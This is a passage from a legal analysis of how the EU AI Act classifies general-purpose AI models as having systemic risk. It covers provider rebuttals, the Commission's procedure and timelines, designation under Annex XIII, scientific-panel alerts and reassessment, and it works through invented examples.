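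Platforms can fall below their thresholds. A Commission spokesperson said in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026) that Meta's Marketplace left the list because it no longer had enough business users. A model's training compute never falls, so an AI provider can't leave the systemic-risk class this way unless the Commission raises the threshold.

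The DMA cases also give providers an argument for considering safeguards. Legislators excluded efficiency arguments in a recital of the DMA, but the AI Act has no comparable passage on safeguards, which are excluded only in the Commission's guidelines. In the ByteDance case, the court rejected a reading of the recital that would have made one presumption impossible to rebut. A provider could raise the same objection to the guidelines if excluding safeguards leaves providers of highly capable models with no realistic way to show that their models present no systemic risk. The Commission could reply that providers can still rely on tests of dangerous skills.

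## How does the Commission decide, and what applies meanwhile?

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a rebuttal that fails but doesn't describe how the Commission decides. The procedure comes from the Commission's guidelines and general EU law. According to Orrick, the Commission hardly dealt with notification in its April 2025 draft of the guidelines and explained how to contest a classification only in the July text. The provider gets a hearing before a rejection but isn't given a date for the decision, and it has to fulfil the systemic-risk duties while it waits.

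### From filing to decision

The European Commission says it will assess the arguments under its own rules of procedure and established principles of EU law. Those rules mostly cover how the Commission works internally, such as who may adopt a decision in its name. A provider's protection therefore comes mainly from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration.

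If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision letter. The provider may comment on the draft and see the Commission's file on its case, within the limits of confidentiality and business secrecy. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

The reply to the draft letter may be the provider's best chance to replace forecasts with measurements. The General Court refused to consider ByteDance's late evidence, so a provider whose training ends before the decision should send its measured scores immediately. The Commission might refuse an entirely new argument, but measured scores that confirm a forecast already in the file only support an argument the provider has already made.

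The Commission doesn't specify how long a provider has to comment on the draft, though it has been much more precise about fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It doesn't cover decisions on rebuttals, but it indicates what the Commission considers a fair hearing.

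| | Proceedings that may end in a fine | Decision on a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider receives first | Preliminary findings | A draft decision letter |
| Time to reply | At least 21 days | Not specified |
| Length of the reply | Up to 50 pages, plus evidence in annexes | Not specified |
| Other companies' secrets in the file | The provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see them, but its own staff can't | The Commission must respect secrecy, by a method it doesn't specify |

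The outcome of a case could depend on whether a provider can see other companies' secrets. Suppose the Commission rejects a rebuttal because confidential notifications from competitors show that similar models performed much better than their developers had forecast. The provider can't answer this without seeing the figures, and the Commission can't simply hand them over. Outside experts could check the comparison without passing the figures on, and the Commission could use the same method for rebuttals. Even in fine proceedings, though, access doesn't extend to the scientific panel's internal documents, so a provider might never see an expert opinion that influenced the result.

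Article 13 of the implementing regulation may apply more broadly than the rest. It requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard when setting a time limit under the AI Act, and lets the Commission extend the limit on a reasoned request. A provider with only three days to answer a draft letter could invoke this article, but the Commission could reply that Article 1 limits the whole regulation to evaluations and fines.

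A provider also has secrets to protect, since a good rebuttal describes the model's architecture and training methods in detail. In proceedings that can lead to a fine, the Commission may treat information as non-confidential if a company fails to identify its secrets when asked. A provider would be wise to mark the secrets in its rebuttal from the start and prepare a version without them.

### Six months of waiting

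Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend any duties. According to the European Commission, they apply as soon as the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which for most models happens when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

The company in the earlier worked example files its notification and rebuttal on 2 November 2026 for a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release it six months later. Suppose the training run lasts twelve weeks and uses compute at a steady rate.

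| Date | What happens | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November 2026 | It files | Continue preparing for the run |
| Monday 7 December | The large pre-training run starts | Have security and a first risk assessment in place |
| Monday 18 January 2027 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Fulfil all the duties in Article 55 |
| Sunday 28 February | The run ends | Test the finished model, including adversarially, and send the scores to the Commission |
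| Monday 3 May | Planned release | Have the risk assessment, mitigations and ordinary documentation ready, and be able to report serious incidents |

The duties on 7 December are the least certain. In its FAQ, the European Commission dates the obligations from when the model meets the compute threshold, which would be 18 January. But in its guidelines, it expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run. Orrick points out that the Commission had promised to clarify which duties apply before release but left this largely unexplained. The earlier date is safer and adds little burden for the company, because securing a computing cluster would be easier before a run than halfway through it.

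If the company follows the Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk, and a Model Report on the model. If it hasn't signed the code, the European Commission expects a report on how it intends to comply with the Act. Either way, the company may have to explain how it manages systemic risks while arguing that its model has none. It could state in these documents that it is complying without giving up its rebuttal.

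If the Commission hasn't decided by 3 May, the company may still release the model but must treat it as a model with systemic risk. If the release is open-source, the company can't yet use the open-source exemptions.

Ignoring the duties has become riskier since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, covers both intentional and negligent infringements, and a company that has read the guidelines can hardly claim it thought its rebuttal suspended the duties. The company would receive preliminary findings and a hearing before any fine, but the Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures on a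 prima facie finding of infringement, which can include keeping the model off the market.

### What acceptance and rejection change

If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, its decision confirms the model's status from the moment it met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The date of the decision therefore matters to the company in the example mainly if the Commission accepts its arguments, because a later acceptance keeps the duties in place for longer.

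| Date of decision | If the Commission accepts | If the Commission rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027, nine weeks after filing | The duties never begin | They begin on 18 January |
| 22 March, twenty weeks after filing | They end after nine weeks, six weeks before release | They have applied since 18 January and continue |
| 31 May, thirty weeks after filing | They end after nineteen weeks, four weeks after release | They have applied since 18 January and continue |

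The Commission's position on acceptance is hard to reconcile with the capability argument. If the Commission agrees on 22 March that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so it is odd to say that the duties applied for nine weeks. The risk argument doesn't raise this problem, because a provider making it accepts that the model has those capabilities.

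This would lead to a dispute only if the company neglected its duties and then succeeded in its rebuttal. If it did no adversarial testing before 22 March, for example, the Commission could still fine it for that period under the guidelines. The company would argue that it couldn't have breached the duties because its model was never in the class they apply to. The Commission would rely on the presumption in Article 51(2), which a provider has to respect until it has rebutted it. That rule is workable during the waiting period, but the Commission would find a fine harder to defend once it had accepted that the presumption was wrong.

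### The conditions on an acceptance

After an acceptance, the European Commission will require the provider to notify it again, with all relevant information, if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, if the provider learns that they will, or if it becomes known that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection.

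The company in the example forecast a score of 42% in software engineering. Suppose the Commission accepts the company's arguments in March, and in September the company plans further reinforcement learning that should raise the score to 75%. The improved version is legally the same model, so the acceptance covers it at first, but the company should notify the Commission as soon as it expects the improvement. The Commission doesn't define a "substantial" change or set a separate deadline for the new notification. Two weeks would be a sensible limit, by analogy with Article 52(1).

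Honest mistakes count too, so the information would be incomplete even if the company accidentally left out a test on which its model equalled the best competitor. It is less clear whether a forecast that turns out too low also counts. The company could say that its information was correct when it filed, but the measured score would probably still be a substantial change in the facts, so the company would have to notify the Commission anyway.

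After a reversal, the model "becomes" a model with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties start again from the reversal and don't cover the months in between. That is fair to a provider whose model improved after the decision, but generous to one that misled the Commission. Article 52 doesn't mention reversal, and a provider might argue that the Commission can't add such a power through guidelines. The Commission would reply that it is only attaching conditions to its own decision. Even after accepting a provider's arguments, the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

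### No deadline for the Commission

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 sets time limits for providers but none for the Commission's decision on a rebuttal, and the guidelines don't add one. The Commission's silence doesn't count as acceptance under the article either. A provider that hears nothing is in the same position as one whose rebuttal was rejected, except that it has no draft letter to answer or reasons to examine.

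Article 41 of the Charter offers some protection by entitling everyone to a decision within a reasonable time. That limit depends on the case, so a company planning a release can't know exactly when the decision is due. If the delay became extreme, the company could ask the EU courts to find that the Commission had failed to act, but in the example the ruling would almost certainly come after the model's release.

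The Commission has a reason to want flexibility. A provider that files before training can offer only forecasts, and the Commission may prefer to see the finished model's scores. In the example, waiting for those scores would delay the decision until at least March. But if the decision took nine weeks, as the ByteDance decision did, the company in the example would have its answer on 4 January, two weeks before the duties begin. The Commission could decide promptly on forecasts and rely on renotification if the model turned out better than expected.

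### Should the duties wait for the decision?

One argument for applying the duties immediately is that a company could finish training a highly capable model and release it within months, before the Commission decides. If it published the weights, or someone stole them, rejecting the rebuttal later couldn't undo that. Suspending the duties during the review would also encourage weak rebuttals, since any provider could postpone its duties by filing one, and a slower review would give it a longer delay. Some of the required work would also support the rebuttal, which needs evidence from tests of dangerous capabilities.

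On the other hand, a successful rebuttal is worth much less because the obligations apply while the Commission decides. Much of the spending on security, evaluation and risk assessment comes before release, so a company that wins on 31 May has already paid for most of the work it argued it didn't have to do. This hurts smaller developers most, and they are also the most likely to train a model that passes the threshold without coming close to the best ones. The Digital Markets Act is more lenient here, since a platform takes on the gatekeeper duties only after the Commission has designated it.

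The Commission's reading is the better one, because Article 51(1) classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 provides for a suspension. The wording of Article 52(3) also supports an argument against that reading, since a model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk when the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, which could mean that the classification has to wait for the rejection.

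Keeping the obligations in force while the Commission decides is also the better policy for security and pre-release testing, where a delay could do irreversible harm. It is harder to justify for reports and documentation, which a provider could complete after a rejection. The Commission's lack of a deadline is a larger problem, because the provider alone bears the burden of any delay. A limit of nine or ten weeks would remove much of the unfairness without letting anyone train or release a dangerous model unsupervised.

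## When can the Commission designate a model itself?

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of its model, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. Article 52 allows this for a model that the provider should have notified, and for a model that falls outside the compute presumption but is equivalent to the most advanced ones. Which of these grounds applies determines when the provider's duties begin, and therefore how much of its past conduct the Commission can punish.

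### Missed notifications and equivalent models

Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". The Commission applies this power to providers that breached their duty to notify. Article 52(4) also lets it designate a model whose provider may not have breached that duty, but it must then show, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

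| | Article 52(1) | Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Above 10^25 FLOP and not notified | Below 10^25 FLOP, but very capable or influential |
| When the systemic-risk duties begin | When the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
| Possible fine for the period before the decision | Yes, for the missing notification and for neglecting the duties | Not for neglecting the duties, which didn't yet apply |

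The company in the last section decided on 19 October 2026 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It had to notify the Commission by 2 November, and its run passes the threshold on 18 January 2027. Suppose it never notifies, and the Commission designates the model on 7 June 2027. By then the notification is 31 weeks late and the company has owed the duties in Article 55 for 20 weeks, so it could be fined both for not notifying and for not meeting those duties. Suppose the Commission also designates another company's efficient model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, under Article 52(4) on the same day. That company's duties begin only on 7 June, so it can't be fined for having done no adversarial testing in May.

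Article 52(4) is the only fair basis for designating the efficient model, because the Commission has told providers below the threshold that it doesn't expect them to notify. The Commission could try to use Article 52(1) against the model too, by arguing that it had high-impact capabilities all along, but that would make the duties retroactive.

A company that never notified may have lost its chance of a rebuttal, because Article 52(2) lets a provider present arguments only "with its notification". The right to request reassessment doesn't help either, since it covers only designations under Article 52(4). The Charter guarantees a hearing before an adverse decision, and the company could still argue there that its model doesn't present systemic risks and that Article 52(1) therefore doesn't apply. It would do better to notify late, with its arguments attached, than to wait for the Commission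 to discover the model.

The guidelines provide no transition period after a designation under Article 52(4). A company that has never assessed systemic risks has to start assessing them on the day it learns of the decision. The hearing should give it some warning, which a careful company would use to prepare.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Commission should base a designation on an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. The recital gives only examples of these criteria. The Commission's older Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, adds evaluations of capabilities, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) adds the number of parameters. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* quotes the two criteria on users in full. Together, these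 sources name the following criteria.

| Criterion | What it indicates | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The size of the model | A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token |
| Quality or size of the training data | How much the model could learn | Quality has no agreed unit |
| Input and output modalities | The kinds of task the model can take on | A model can handle many formats badly |
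| Evaluations of capabilities | What the model can actually do | A provider may hold a model back on tests |
| Autonomy | How much it can do without supervision | The software around the model affects this |
| Scalability | How far its use or performance can grow | The term covers several different things |
| Access to tools | What it can do beyond producing an answer | Customers can add tools later |
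| Registered business users | Its reach among companies | Registration doesn't prove use |
| Registered end-users | Its reach among individuals | People who download a model need not register |

Training compute remains relevant below the threshold, because recital 111 treats it as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is a more plausible candidate for designation than one trained with 8 × 10^23. But the Commission is unlikely to designate a model for its compute alone, because that would amount to lowering the threshold without a delegated act.

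Evaluations are the most direct evidence of equivalent capabilities. The Commission could use the benchmark method that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. They warn that the result is only as general as the tests, and that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities. The case for designating the protein model ESM3 is based on its biological skills, which an average over general tests would therefore miss. The Commission would also have to show that such a specialised model is general-purpose.

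The recital gives the criteria no fixed weights, so the Commission has wide discretion and a provider can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. The General Court's annulment of Marketplace's designation under the Digital Markets Act suggests that a decision would be vulnerable to challenge if it relied on old user figures or listed the criteria without explaining how they led to the result. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria through a delegated act, for example by adding a minimum number of end-users.

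### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Under Annex XIII, as quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach*, the Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once it "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This presumption establishes only one criterion. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically place a model in the systemic-risk class or require its provider to notify anyone. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number, but its presumption that a platform is a gateway also requires 45 million monthly end-users in the EU, while the AI Act's presumption has no end-user threshold.

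The words "made available" make the threshold easier to reach than it looks. If a cloud company with 12,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a new model to its catalogue, the model is arguably available to all of them immediately, even if only 40 ever try it. A provider would reply that the annex is about impact, and that a model nobody uses has none. That argument is sensible, but the provider would need usage data to support it.

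*General-Purpose AI Model Reach* would measure reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, while someone who reads an article written by the chatbot doesn't, because almost every internet user would otherwise be within reach of the largest models. Companies that host models would report three monthly figures:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests to the model through an app or website;
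- internet addresses that do so without registration;
- users who do so through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model directly.

The study combines these figures because one API customer may run an app with a million users. It rejects downloads, search volume and press coverage as substitutes because they measure popularity and can't be limited to use in the EU. Surveys are also unsuitable because chatbot users rarely know which model version they are using. According to the study, a reporting threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, but it suggests that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when it affects millions. The study does not settle whether the Act permits the Commission to demand such reports.

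### Is wide reach enough on its own?

Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a), which suggests that impact alone could be enough. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it says a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The European Commission also accepted in its older Q&A that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out longer tasks).

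A policy argument also supports this reading. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach* describes how a mediocre model could influence public debate if millions of people used it and it consistently favoured one political view or repeated the same error about climate change. Each conversation would have a tiny effect, but the effects would add up. Such harm doesn't require a highly capable model or a malicious user. According to the study, risks from reach are almost certainly already materialising, although they are probably less severe than the risks from dangerous capabilities.

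The narrower reading starts from Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach appears later in the definition, as one way such a risk can affect the Union market. On this reading, reach can make a capability-related risk systemic but can't replace the capability. Since Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model only "as presenting systemic risks", the definition limits every designation. Recital 111 supports this reading because it also attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", and a recital can't override an article in any case.

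Each reading leaves some of the text without a clear purpose. If reach alone is enough, the reference to high-impact capabilities in Article 3(65) has no effect for widely used models. If high-impact capabilities are always necessary, it is hard to see why Article 51(1)(b) mentions impact separately, since a model with those capabilities already qualifies under point (a). Part of the problem is that point (b) refers to an impact equivalent to one set out in point (a), which sets out only capabilities.

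The narrower reading is stronger because it follows the definition. Impact can still count under this reading if "equivalent" requires less than "match or exceed". Wide reach could then justify designating a model slightly behind the best ones. The Commission would have a much weaker case for designating a popular model that is far behind them.

Some of the extra duties would also do little to address the risks of a model designated only for its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach* found that most commitments in the third draft of the Code of Practice were general enough to cover these risks, for example by including tests for bias in a model's risk report. But the draft concentrated on dangerous capabilities, and the company would have to pay for measures such as protecting the model's weights against theft, which would do little about political bias.

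### Who can raise the alarm

The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The Commission says most work at universities and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The members also include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, whose benchmark method could help decide whether a model qualifies. The panel's fields include cyber offence, compute measurement and capability evaluation. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

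*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for membership. Experts serve renewable terms of two years. No country may have more than three, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must also publish declarations of interest.

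According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel doesn't have to prove at this stage that the model belongs in the class. The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

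Article 52(4) refers only to the alert about a concrete risk. This looks like a gap, because an alert that a model meets the classification conditions seems a more obvious reason to designate it. One explanation is that such alerts mainly concern models that providers should have notified, which the Commission can designate under Article 52(1). The omission has little practical effect, because the Commission can act on its own initiative whichever kind of alert it receives. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* also treats both kinds as grounds for follow-up, such as an investigation.

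A simple majority of all members must approve an alert, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 16 November 2026, the deadline is 30 November. But if the AI Office asks the panel for more information on 25 November and receives it on 9 December, the alert is complete only on 9 December and the deadline moves to 23 December.

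An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to decide quickly on the next step, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model. The two weeks don't limit how long an investigation may last. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for help in obtaining information, but the implementing regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measures.

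The panel also has fewer resources for its own initiatives than for work that the AI Office requests. Members can prepare an alert whenever they like, but the European Commission pays them only for tasks from the AI Office. To obtain a provider's documents, an appointed rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, and the AI Office may still refuse. Since the Commission appoints rapporteurs, members may have to rely on public information to investigate a model that the AI Office would rather leave alone.

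### Getting the evidence

Nobody has to tell the Commission that a model below the threshold might be highly capable. To assess such a model, the Commission can start with the technical documentation that providers must keep and hand over on request. Open-source providers are exempt from preparing this documentation for models outside the systemic-risk class, but the AI Office or any member of the scientific panel can download and test those models.

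Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The Commission's 2026 implementing regulation covers access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission must specify what access it needs and on what conditions. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, including members of the scientific panel. If the evaluation could affect a member's impartiality in another panel task, another member must take over that task.

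These powers help the Commission designate models because a provider can be fined for refusing to cooperate even if its model turns out not to be a systemic-risk model. According to ai-act-law.eu, the grounds for a fine include ignoring a request under Article 91, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and withholding access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Article 90(2) expressly allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter after a qualified alert.

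User numbers are harder to obtain than test results. The provider of an open-weight model knows how many people use its own app, but often doesn't know how many use the model through other companies. The Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91, but a company that only hosts someone else's model may not count as a provider.

### Two models below the threshold

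This example compares an efficient model that matches much larger competitors with a popular model that doesn't. Both have passed the earlier test for general-purpose models. All figures are invented. The scores are averages of the three tests in the earlier rebuttal example, on which the best competitor reached 83% in October 2026.

| | Efficient model | Popular model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
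| Parameters | 800 billion, 60 billion of them active | 25 billion |
| Training data | 22 trillion tokens, carefully filtered | 20 trillion tokens |
| Modalities | Text and images in, text out | Text and images in, text out |
| Average test score | 81% | 45% |
| Autonomy | Completes 67% of long tasks | Completes 18% of long tasks |
| Scalability | Costs more to run per user | Cheap enough to offer free of charge |
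| Tools | Can run code and use a browser | Can search the web |
| Registered business users in the EU | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Registered end-users in the EU | 400,000 | 30 million |

The efficient model is a good candidate for designation. Its scores are within two points of the best competitor's, and it can carry out long tasks with tools. Its data help explain how it reached this level with relatively little compute. It can be designated despite having few users, because Article 51(1)(b) requires either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The provider could object that 81% doesn't "match or exceed" 83%. The Commission would answer that the comparison is with the most advanced models as a group, and that Annex XIII requires only equivalence.

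The provider has a better objection if the investigation is slow. Under the guidelines, when a provider files a rebuttal, the Commission compares the model with its competitors at the time of notification, but the guidelines set no comparison date for a designation. If the Commission decides in June 2027 and the best competitor has reached 93% by then, the gap will have grown from 2 points to 12. A designation based on the October scores would repeat the mistake that the General Court found in the Marketplace decision. The Commission would need to test again, and might find that the model no longer qualifies.

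The popular model looks unimpressive on every criterion except cost and number of users. Its 14,000 business users trigger the presumption of a high market impact, and its 30 million end-users strengthen it. On the broad reading of Article 51(1)(b), the Commission could designate the model on that basis. On the narrower reading it couldn't, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model's average of 45% is far below that level. Evidence that the model had misled millions of voters would show serious harm, but the objection would remain because less capable models can mislead voters too.

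## How can a provider end or challenge the classification?

If the Commission designated a model under Article 52(4), its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider whose model was classified because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP has no such right, even though newer models will surpass its model too. Either provider can challenge a Commission decision in court. But the EU courts judge a decision on the facts when the Commission made it, so they can't end a model's classification merely because the model has since become outdated.

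### Reassessment under Article 52(5)

Only the provider can request a reassessment. The European Commission wants these requests submitted through EU SEND, the platform it also uses for notifications. Under Article 52(5), a request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A provider therefore can't repeat its arguments from the hearing or rely on an old mistake it has only just found. For example, if the Commission misread a test result in January and the provider notices in August, the reason did not arise after the decision, and the provider should have raised it in court.

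The Commission must take the request into account, but it only "may" decide to reassess, so it can refuse to reopen the case. If it does reopen it, it assesses whether the model can still be considered to present systemic risks under the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52(5) sets no deadline for either step and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. The article imposes this second wait only when the Commission decides "following its reassessment", so if the Commission refuses to reassess, the provider could file another request as soon as it has something new to report.

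Suppose that on 12 January 2027 the Commission designates the efficient model from the previous section, which was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company learns of this the same day. In the Commission's tests, the model scored 81% and the best competitor scored 85%.

| Date | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January 2027 | The Commission designates the model | The duties in Article 55 begin |
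| Monday 22 March | The time for going to court ends | The designation becomes final |
| Monday 12 July | Six months have passed | The company may request reassessment |
| Wednesday 14 July | The company files its request | The duties continue |
| Monday 4 October | The Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation | A second wait begins |
| Tuesday 14 December | The time for challenging the October decision ends | |
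| Tuesday 4 April 2028 | Six months have passed again | The company may file a second request |

The company waits two extra days in July to avoid a dispute about how to count the six months. Its deadline to sue falls 16 weeks before it can ask for a reassessment, so it has to decide whether to sue before it can try the cheaper procedure.

### Is falling behind a new reason?

By July 2027, the best competitor scores 94% and eight other companies have models above 81%. The designated model hasn't changed, and the company's only new reason is that its competitors have improved.

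This should be enough for a model that the Commission designated for its capabilities. The designation depended on equivalence to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. The test under Article 52(5) is whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks. The article also doesn't repeat the words "specific characteristics", which limit a rebuttal to facts about the model, so a request can rest on what competitors have released.

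The Commission could reply that most of the Annex XIII criteria do not depend on competitors. The model has the same number of parameters and the same tools as in January, and if it could help someone attack a power grid then, it still can. The argument from parameters and tools is weak, because the criteria only serve to establish equivalence. The argument from continuing danger is more serious. The company's best answer is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a risk that many ordinary models share is hard to describe that way. Still, the Commission would have good grounds to keep the designation if the model remained among the best at something dangerous.

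The company also needs to show that its own model has not improved, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. If the company had raised its score to 90% since January, the gap would still be four points and the company would have no new reason to give.

If a model was designated for its reach, its provider would do better to show that it has lost most of its users than that it has fallen further behind in capabilities. The popular model in the previous section, for example, was already far behind, so a wider gap would change little.

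It is less clear whether a provider can end the classification by removing a feature. Access to tools is one of the Annex XIII criteria, so stopping a model from running code changes a relevant fact, but it is also a safeguard. The Commission refuses to consider safeguards in a rebuttal. The guidelines don't extend that refusal to reassessment, but the Commission would probably apply the same reasoning, particularly if the provider could quickly restore the feature.

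### No express exit for threshold models

Suppose another company trains a model with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission on 25 January 2027. The model is one of the best available when it comes out that summer, so the company files no rebuttal. By 2029, dozens of models are better. The company can't request reassessment, because the Commission never designated its model. It can't present a rebuttal either, because Article 52(2) requires the arguments to come with the notification, which it filed two years earlier. If the Commission had designated a competitor's equally capable model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the competitor could have requested reassessment six months after the designation.

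Neither the Act nor the guidelines let a provider whose rebuttal failed submit a new one when its competitors' models have improved, although the European Commission can reverse a successful rebuttal if the provider's own model improves.

Recital 111 is slightly broader than Article 52(5). In the European Commission's text, it allows reassessment for a provider "whose model has been designated", without mentioning paragraph 4. This might help a provider whose model the Commission designated because the provider hadn't notified, but it doesn't help one that notified correctly, since its model was never designated.

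On one reading, an outdated model leaves the class automatically, because Article 51(1)(a) applies to models that have high-impact capabilities and an outdated model no longer has them. This reading fits the definition, but the presumption in Article 51(2) rests on training compute, which never falls, and the provider has no clear procedure for rebutting it later. A provider that simply stopped fulfilling its duties would have to prove its case after the Commission had started proceedings to fine it. Three other routes are safer, though none is certain to work.

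The first solution is for the Commission to raise the threshold by delegated act. If it chose 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to the model trained with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the most legally sound solution, and probably the one the legislators had in mind, but a provider can't force the Commission to adopt it. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets companies sue an institution for failing to act only if the missing measure should have been addressed to them, which isn't true of a general threshold.

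A provider could also send a second notification with new arguments. Article 52 doesn't prohibit this, and the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", so a new notification should lead to a new comparison. But because Article 52(1) doesn't require a second notification, the Commission could treat it as a letter with no legal effect, so this route depends mostly on the AI Office's goodwill.

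The third route is a request under general principles of EU law. In the 2001 Inpesca case, which concerned aid for a fishing vessel, the EU's lower court accepted that substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to reconsider a final decision. A provider whose rebuttal failed could rely on this, because the rejection is a decision that the Commission can be asked to reconsider. The provider could also argue that models can leave the Commission's list, since Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep it up to date. It could add that equal treatment calls for a procedure like the one for designated models. The Commission would answer that the legislators chose to treat threshold models differently from designated ones and gave them a rebuttal instead.

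This is the best option for a provider whose rebuttal was rejected. It is weaker for a provider that never filed one, because the classification follows directly from the Act and there is no earlier decision to reopen. Such a provider could still ask the Commission to confirm that its model has left the class, and it might be able to challenge a refusal in court. Filing a rebuttal at the start produces a decision, so it may be worthwhile even if its chances are modest, provided the arguments are serious.

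### Procedural rights before a decision

Article 94 of the AI Act adds more precise rights to the hearing that the Charter guarantees, by applying Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to providers of general-purpose AI models, with the necessary adaptations. That article was written for companies whose products a national authority is inspecting. It contains three safeguards:

- the authority must give the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order;
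- it must send the decision to the company without delay and inform it of the available remedies and their time limits;
- it must first give the company at least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

In an urgent case, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision.

The guidelines set no time limit for providers to answer a draft rejection. The minimum of 10 working days would provide one. If the Commission sent the draft on Monday 1 March 2027, the provider would have until at least Monday 15 March. By comparison, ByteDance replied within a week to the Commission's preliminary views on its gatekeeper status, according to the General Court of the European Union.

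A provider has a good claim to the 10 days, both before a rejection and before a designation, because Article 94 covers providers of general-purpose AI models and Article 18 covers any measure or decision. The Commission might argue that Article 94 doesn't apply to decisions under Article 52, because Article 94 is in a section on supervision and enforcement in a different chapter, but the wording of Article 94 doesn't limit it to that section.

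Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, covers evaluations and fines. It mentions neither Article 52 nor Article 94, so its procedural safeguards don't cover rebuttals, designations or reassessments.

The regulation can still affect a classification dispute indirectly. The Commission may evaluate a model under Article 92 and later use the results to designate it. The provider can object in writing if it thinks a Commission-appointed expert isn't independent, and the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission also opens proceedings for a fine, the documents the provider's outside advisers see there may be used in related court cases under the AI Act. These could include competitors' test results, which the provider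 may not have seen during the rebuttal.

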